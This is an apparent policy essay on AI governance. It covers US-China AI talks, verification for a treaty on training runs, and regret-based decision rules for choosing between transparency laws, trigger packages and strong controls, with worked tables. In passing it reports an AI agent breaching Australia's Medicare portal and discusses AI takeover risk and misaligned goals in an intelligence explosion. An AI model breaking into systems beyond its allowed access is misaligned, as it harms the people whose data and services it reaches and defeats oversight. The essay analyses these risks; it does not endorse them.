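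The nuclear test ban shows how the available verification methods can shape a treaty. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. An early AI agreement might similarly cover the largest training runs and leave out algorithmic research. Such an agreement would help for a year or two but would not solve the problem.

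### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before the United States and China began their AI dialogue, one consultant expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up. American officials had left chip controls out of their proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

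On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

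A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel's usefulness also depends on domestic reporting laws, because a government can only pass on a warning it has received. If the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Washington might have heard about it first from Beijing. Better incident reporting at home would also make the channel more credible.

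The American position on international limits is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. Bessent then explained that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In September he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as quoted in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

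These statements conflict less than they appear to. The administration accepts limits on how people use AI, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions and preventing terrorists from getting advanced models. Neither limit would reduce American companies' lead. The administration rejects limits on how fast companies develop AI, which are the kind a slowdown would require.

China's official statements are more supportive of AI safety but not much more specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), an account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's record mentions no specific mechanism for this.

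Three days before that meeting, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement as a very plain idea.

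Each side also doubts the other's motives. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Many Americans would suspect the same motive behind a Chinese proposal for a pause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but neither has publicly asked the other to slow down.

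### Which preparations would save the most time?

Low-regret measures can't create the political will that an agreement needs, but they can shorten the work that remains once the will exists. IFP recommends a consortium to develop verification technology, prizes for building it and for breaking it, and a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants the American and Chinese governments to harmonise their guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each would accept.

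Shared guidelines are the quickest of these. Experts in both countries already use a threshold near 10^26 operations, and companies from both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Agreement on what counts as a frontier model or a serious incident might save negotiators several months. But such an agreement would do little by itself, since the Seoul commitments were voluntary and Kornbluh counts them among the industry's many promises to police itself.

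Verification research could save years. Suppose the technology takes three years to develop, a treaty takes a year and a half to negotiate, and the equipment takes a year to install. A cruder agreement that relied on inspectors and satellites to enforce a halt might take only six months beyond the negotiations. These durations are guesses, and optimistic by the standards of arms control. The table uses the same constant yearly chance of transformative AI as before and assumes that both governments want an agreement from the start.

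| Route to an agreement | Years until it works | Median arrival in two years | Median arrival in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the technology, then negotiate, then install it | 5.5 | 15% | 68% |
| Negotiate while researchers develop the technology, then install it | 4 | 25% | 76% |
| Use inspectors and satellites to enforce a halt | 2 | 50% | 87% |

Doing the research and the negotiations at the same time improves the odds by about ten percentage points on either forecast. The benefit could be larger if the political will comes later. If a serious accident in 2029 persuaded both governments to negotiate, three years of research already done would leave them two and a half years from a working agreement instead of five and a half. The programme is an unusually good bargain because it might begin with only tens of millions of dollars of equipment, and it does not reduce American companies'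 lead.

If the median forecast puts transformative AI two years away, however, only the cruder agreement has even odds of being ready in time. Governments that take short timelines seriously would therefore have to prepare for inspections and shutdowns as well as for more sophisticated technology. They would need lists of large data centres, trained inspectors, and draft terms for admitting foreign inspectors. Intelligence agencies could start on the lists immediately, because that requires neither China's consent nor new devices.

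## How should the regret of doing too little be weighed?

Preparing for inspections and shutdowns takes money and political effort, which a government will regret spending if transformative AI turns out to be decades away. People who call a policy "low-regret" usually consider only this mistake, as Clark did with his list of regrettable steps. A full account also has to include what a government would regret not having done if it bet on long timelines and was wrong.

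### Two rules for choosing

The formal definition of regret covers both mistakes. Suppose a government lists the policies it could adopt and the futures that might occur. L(a, s) is the total loss if it adopts policy a and future s occurs, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy. Its regret is then

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − (the smallest loss that any listed policy has in s)

The best policy for a given future has zero regret in that future.

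The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the best-known rule for using these numbers in 1951. As Bonanno explains in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (2021), this rule, called minimax regret, is meant for people who can't assign probabilities to the futures at all. They work out the largest regret each policy could bring and choose the policy for which it is smallest:

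choose a to minimise max over s of R(a, s)

Someone who does have probabilities, p(s), can minimise expected regret instead:

choose a to minimise Σ p(s) × R(a, s)

The policy with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the lowest expected loss, because regret in each future is a policy's loss minus an amount that is the same for every policy. Minimax regret may reject that policy if it does very badly in one future, however unlikely that future is.

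No theorem settles which decision rule to use. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that nearly all researchers would discard a "dominated" option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. They think rules for choosing among the remaining options can be reasonable, but none is best. They like minimax regret because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best available option.

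Some climate economists combine averaging with minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 model structures. It averages over the uncertain parameters, then applies minimax regret across the structures, which nobody knows how to weight. As the title indicates, this favours faster emissions cuts.

### An example with invented numbers

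Suppose a government is choosing among three policies:

- transparency only, meaning laws like SB 53
- a trigger package, which adds a power to restrict models once someone finds a defined danger
- strong controls, meaning compulsory approval and limits on automated research from the start

"Short timelines" here means transformative AI arrives within five years. All the losses are invented and scaled so that 100 is the loss if timelines are short and the government has only transparency rules.

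| Policy | Loss, short timelines | Loss, long timelines | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency only | 100 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Trigger package | 75 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Strong controls | 60 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Strong controls still lose 60 if timelines are short, because they prevent only part of the harm. If timelines are long, they lose 10 more than transparency because they delay useful products. Transparency has no regret in that case, which is why people call it low-regret, but its regret if timelines are short is the largest in the table.

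Minimax regret picks strong controls. Under expected regret, the choice depends on p, the probability of short timelines. The expected regrets are:

- transparency only: 40p
- trigger package: 15p + 2(1 − p)
- strong controls: 10(1 − p)

Transparency alone is best if p is below about 0.07, the trigger package between 0.07 and 0.35, and strong controls above 0.35. The two rules therefore lead to different choices whenever p is below 0.35.

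Published forecasts fall on both sides of that line. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a p of very roughly 8%. If the yearly chance is constant, a forecast with a ten-year median implies 29%, and one with a two-year median implies 82%.

| Chance of short timelines | Expected regret, transparency only | Expected regret, trigger package | Expected regret, strong controls |
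|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.2 | **3.0** | 9.2 |
| 29% | 11.6 | **5.8** | 7.1 |
| 82% | 32.8 | 12.7 | **1.8** |

The trigger package does well here because its losses in the table are based on a trigger that works. The trigger could fail if testers miss the danger or the official in charge declines to act. If the package's loss under short timelines is 95 instead of 75, the package is never the best choice, and strong controls are best whenever p is above 0.2. If a working trigger brings the loss down to 75 and a failed one leaves it at 100, the trigger has to work at least roughly a third of the time for the package to be best at some value of p.

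### Problems with minimax regret

The obvious objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when people have estimates of them. Suppose someone adds a third future, in which timelines are long but a government uses its AI controls to make itself a permanent dictatorship. Strong controls lose 200 in that future, and the other policies lose the same as in the original long-timelines future. The largest regret of strong controls rises to 199, so the minimax-regret choice changes to the trigger package, even if the chance of the third future is one in a billion.

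The rule's recommendation also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the two-future example also included a crash programme to speed AI up, which loses 200 if timelines are short and gains 6 if they are long. No cautious government would choose it, and its largest regret is 140. But the best result under long timelines is now a gain of 6, which raises every other policy's regret in that future by 7. The largest regret of strong controls rises from 10 to 17, while that of the trigger package stays at 15, so the rule again switches to the trigger package. A lobbyist could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a policy that nobody would adopt. Expected regret doesn't have this flaw, because adding an option can't change how the existing ones rank against each other.

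Minimax regret is less conservative than choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes. In the original table, strong controls would be the best choice under the worst-outcome rule even if they lost 59 under long timelines. Under minimax regret, they stop being the best choice once that loss exceeds 16.

A sensible compromise is to agree on a range for p instead of a single number. For each p in the range, the government calculates the gap between each policy's expected regret and that of the best policy. It then picks the policy whose largest gap is smallest. If the range is 8% to 29%, it picks the trigger package, which is best throughout. If the range extends to 82%, it picks strong controls, whose largest gap is 6.2, compared with 10.9 for the trigger package and 31 for transparency alone. People then have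 to argue about which forecasts a government must take seriously, which is more useful than arguing about which rule to use.

### Keeping options open

Both rules treat the decision as final, but a government that starts with transparency can add controls later. Economists have studied the value of waiting since 1974, when Claude Henry and Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) described what is now known as the irreversibility effect. If a step can't be undone, its benefits are uncertain and more information is coming, it can be better to wait even when waiting has drawbacks.

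Suppose a dam is worth 10 if a planner builds it now and 9 if she builds it in ten years. By then, she will know whether the valley it would flood is worth 16 or nothing, which are equally likely. If she ignores the chance to learn, she builds now because the dam is worth 10 and the valley is worth 8 on average. If she waits, she can keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average of 12.5.

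Opponents of early AI regulation can use this argument by treating a strict law as the dam. Critics of low-regret packages can use it too, because a catastrophe is harder to reverse than a law. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analysed cases in which the irreversible mistake is a failure to act, which they call a "sin of omission". Their example is a lake that fills with nutrients until the trout die and a less desirable fish replaces them. Cleaning the water afterwards may not bring the trout back. A government can lift pollution controls that prove unnecessary, but it can't undo the damage if it waits past the critical period. AI has similar critical periods, such as the time before a company publishes a dangerous model's weights.

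Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two effects that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Policies impose costs that nobody can recover, which favours waiting, and environmental damage is often permanent, which favours acting now. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds political inflexibility to the costs of acting and notes that the economic effect, which favours waiting, is often larger. But that finding comes from environmental policy, where damage usually builds up slowly, and it may not hold for a technology that could do permanent harm within months.

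Political inflexibility is a problem in the United States. Winter and Bullock argue against a ban on state AI laws because it would be hard to reverse, noting that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. A bad licensing law would be hard to reverse for the same reason. But the low number is also a reason not to wait, since it shows that Congress rarely passes new laws.

Legislators can make a rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date. Suppose strong controls expire after a few years unless Congress renews them, and this cuts their loss under long timelines from 11 to 5. Strong controls then have the lowest expected regret whenever p is above 0.12, compared with 0.35 without the expiry date. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that governments be able to act early and scale up their response, and that they adjust the rules as conditions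 change.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann point out that Fisher's 1974 paper with Arrow assumed information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. In AI, people have learned much of what they know about dangerous capabilities by building more capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A long pause would therefore slow some of the learning that is supposed to justify it. This also weakens the case for delaying regulation while development continues, because the experiment that reveals a danger may also cause the harm.

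Economists have also disputed whether the irreversibility effect holds when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing, as with how strictly to regulate. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that it holds widely and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. That supports taking irreversibility seriously in AI policy, but it doesn't establish whether a government should give more weight to the catastrophe or to the entrenched rule.

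### Extreme losses

Some people think the possible loss from AI is so large that it alone settles how to weigh the regret of doing too little. Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind, about climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose a disaster ten times as bad is always one-twentieth as likely. Each tenfold increase in severity then adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. If the worse disaster is one-fifth as likely, each increase adds twice as much as the last, and the total grows without limit.

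Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people can't rule out the second case when they have no experience of the extremes. The cost-benefit result then depends mostly on disasters that nobody has seen. In one of his calculations, a society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a roughly 0.5% risk that life ends. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable disasters, though he found climate change more worrying and admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

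In the AI example, suppose the losses under short timelines are ten times as large for every policy, rising to 1,000, 750 and 600. Strong controls then have the lowest expected regret whenever p is above about 5%, and transparency alone is best only if p is below 0.8%. For someone who accepts these numbers, the debate about timelines has little effect on which policy to choose.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, namely that the probability of a disaster falls very slowly as its severity increases and that the possible loss is unlimited. If the loss were unlimited, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. Nordhaus suggested treating the worst outcome as extremely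 bad but not infinitely bad.

His other objection matters more for AI. The theorem contains no policies, so it describes how bad the future might be but not what anyone can do about it. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. Similarly, adding 1,000 to every policy's loss under short timelines leaves all the regrets unchanged. An argument that superintelligence would be terrible therefore supports strong controls only if those controls would make it less terrible or less likely.

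Nordhaus is right that imagining a large enough loss doesn't justify unlimited expense. But the case for strong controls can rest on finite losses. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and at that level a finite catastrophe is enough to dominate the calculation. Nordhaus also ends by warning economists to stay alert to extreme events, and he lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic ones.

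### When the controls cause the catastrophe

Weitzman also asked how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of the proposed remedies, such as geoengineering. Controls on AI have extreme risks of their own. A government that can decide who may build powerful AI could use that power to entrench itself. A long slowdown could also let a less careful developer in another country take the lead. Transparency laws carry little of either risk.

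Suppose strong controls add the same extra loss in both futures. If a lasting dictatorship would be a loss of 200 on the example's scale, an extra loss of 10 means the controls raise the chance of one by five percentage points.

| Extra loss from strong controls | Minimax regret picks | Strong controls have the lowest expected regret if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong controls | 0.35 |
| 5 | Trigger package | 0.57 |
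| 10 | Trigger package | 0.78 |
| 15 | Trigger package | Never |

An extra loss of only 2.5 from strong controls makes them tie with the trigger package under minimax regret. At 15, the trigger package does as well as strong controls under short timelines and better under long ones, so strong controls are dominated and lose under every reasonable decision rule. If the only danger is that a careless rival takes the lead, most of the extra loss falls under short timelines, but a loss of 15 there is enough to give the same result.

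This is a serious reply to the critics of low-regret packages, and it applies most strongly to long pauses and wide official discretion. A 90-day wait for each new model would take about two years to use up an eight-month lead over Chinese developers, so it adds little risk of their catching up in the period that matters most to people with short timelines. Winter and Bullock suggest limiting the risk of governments abusing their power by requiring them to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would help against a government that wanted to use AI for repression, but less against one that denied licences to its opponents.

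The other two policies also carry some of these risks. A trigger package, for example, creates an emergency power that officials could abuse. Suppose these risks add a loss of 10 to strong controls and 3 to the trigger package. Transparency alone is then best if p is below 0.19, and strong controls are best if p is above 0.65.

Doing little can also concentrate power if one company automates its research first and nobody can check what it does. An unprepared government may also overreact. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would ban private work on transformative AI and run its own version of the Manhattan Project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock think this outcome is more likely if the government has no better option ready. Anyone who adds the risk of tyranny to the strong-controls row therefore also has to estimate it for the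 other rows.

### What people disagree about

The example has many numbers, but a choice between transparency alone and strong controls depends on just three: p, the benefit b of controls if timelines are short, and their extra cost c if timelines are long. Strong controls have the lower expected regret if p is above

c / (b + c)

In the original table, b is 40 and c is 10, which gives a break-even chance of 20%.

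| Benefit of controls if timelines are short | Extra cost of 3 if timelines are long | Extra cost of 10 | Extra cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 40 | 7% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 23% | 50% | 80% |

Two people with the same timeline forecast can reach opposite conclusions about strong controls. Someone in the top left of this table should support them even at the expert panel's forecast of about 8%, while someone in the bottom right should oppose them at almost any forecast.

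Many disputes about low-regret packages are of this kind. Winter and Bullock, like MIRI's Barnett and Scher, think transformative AI could arrive soon. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run risk of catastrophe, so their b is small. They also regard lost innovation as the only serious cost, so their c is large. Barnett and Scher think uncontrolled development would probably end in extinction, so their b is enormous. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from all four mainly in the value they give p.

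*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under staff direction, makes the same point about forecasts. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently. A forecast also rarely indicates whether a policy would change the odds. A better estimate of p would help, but it wouldn't provide an estimate of b.

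Of the three, c is probably the easiest to learn about. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that short, limited controls place little burden on the companies, but they don't show how much ten years of licensing would burden everyone else.

Events will also narrow the disagreement about p, perhaps too late to be useful. Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose in advance which indicators would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI systems independently finishing software projects that last several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

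The benefit b is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented. It also depends on how soon the rule takes effect. If the median time until transformative AI arrives is two years, a rule that takes 2.5 years to work would be ready in about 30% of the cases in which transformative AI arrives within five years. That cuts the expected benefit from 40 to 12 and raises the break-even chance from 20% to 46%. An equally protective rule that took six months would be ready in about 81% of those cases, and its break-even chance would be 24%.
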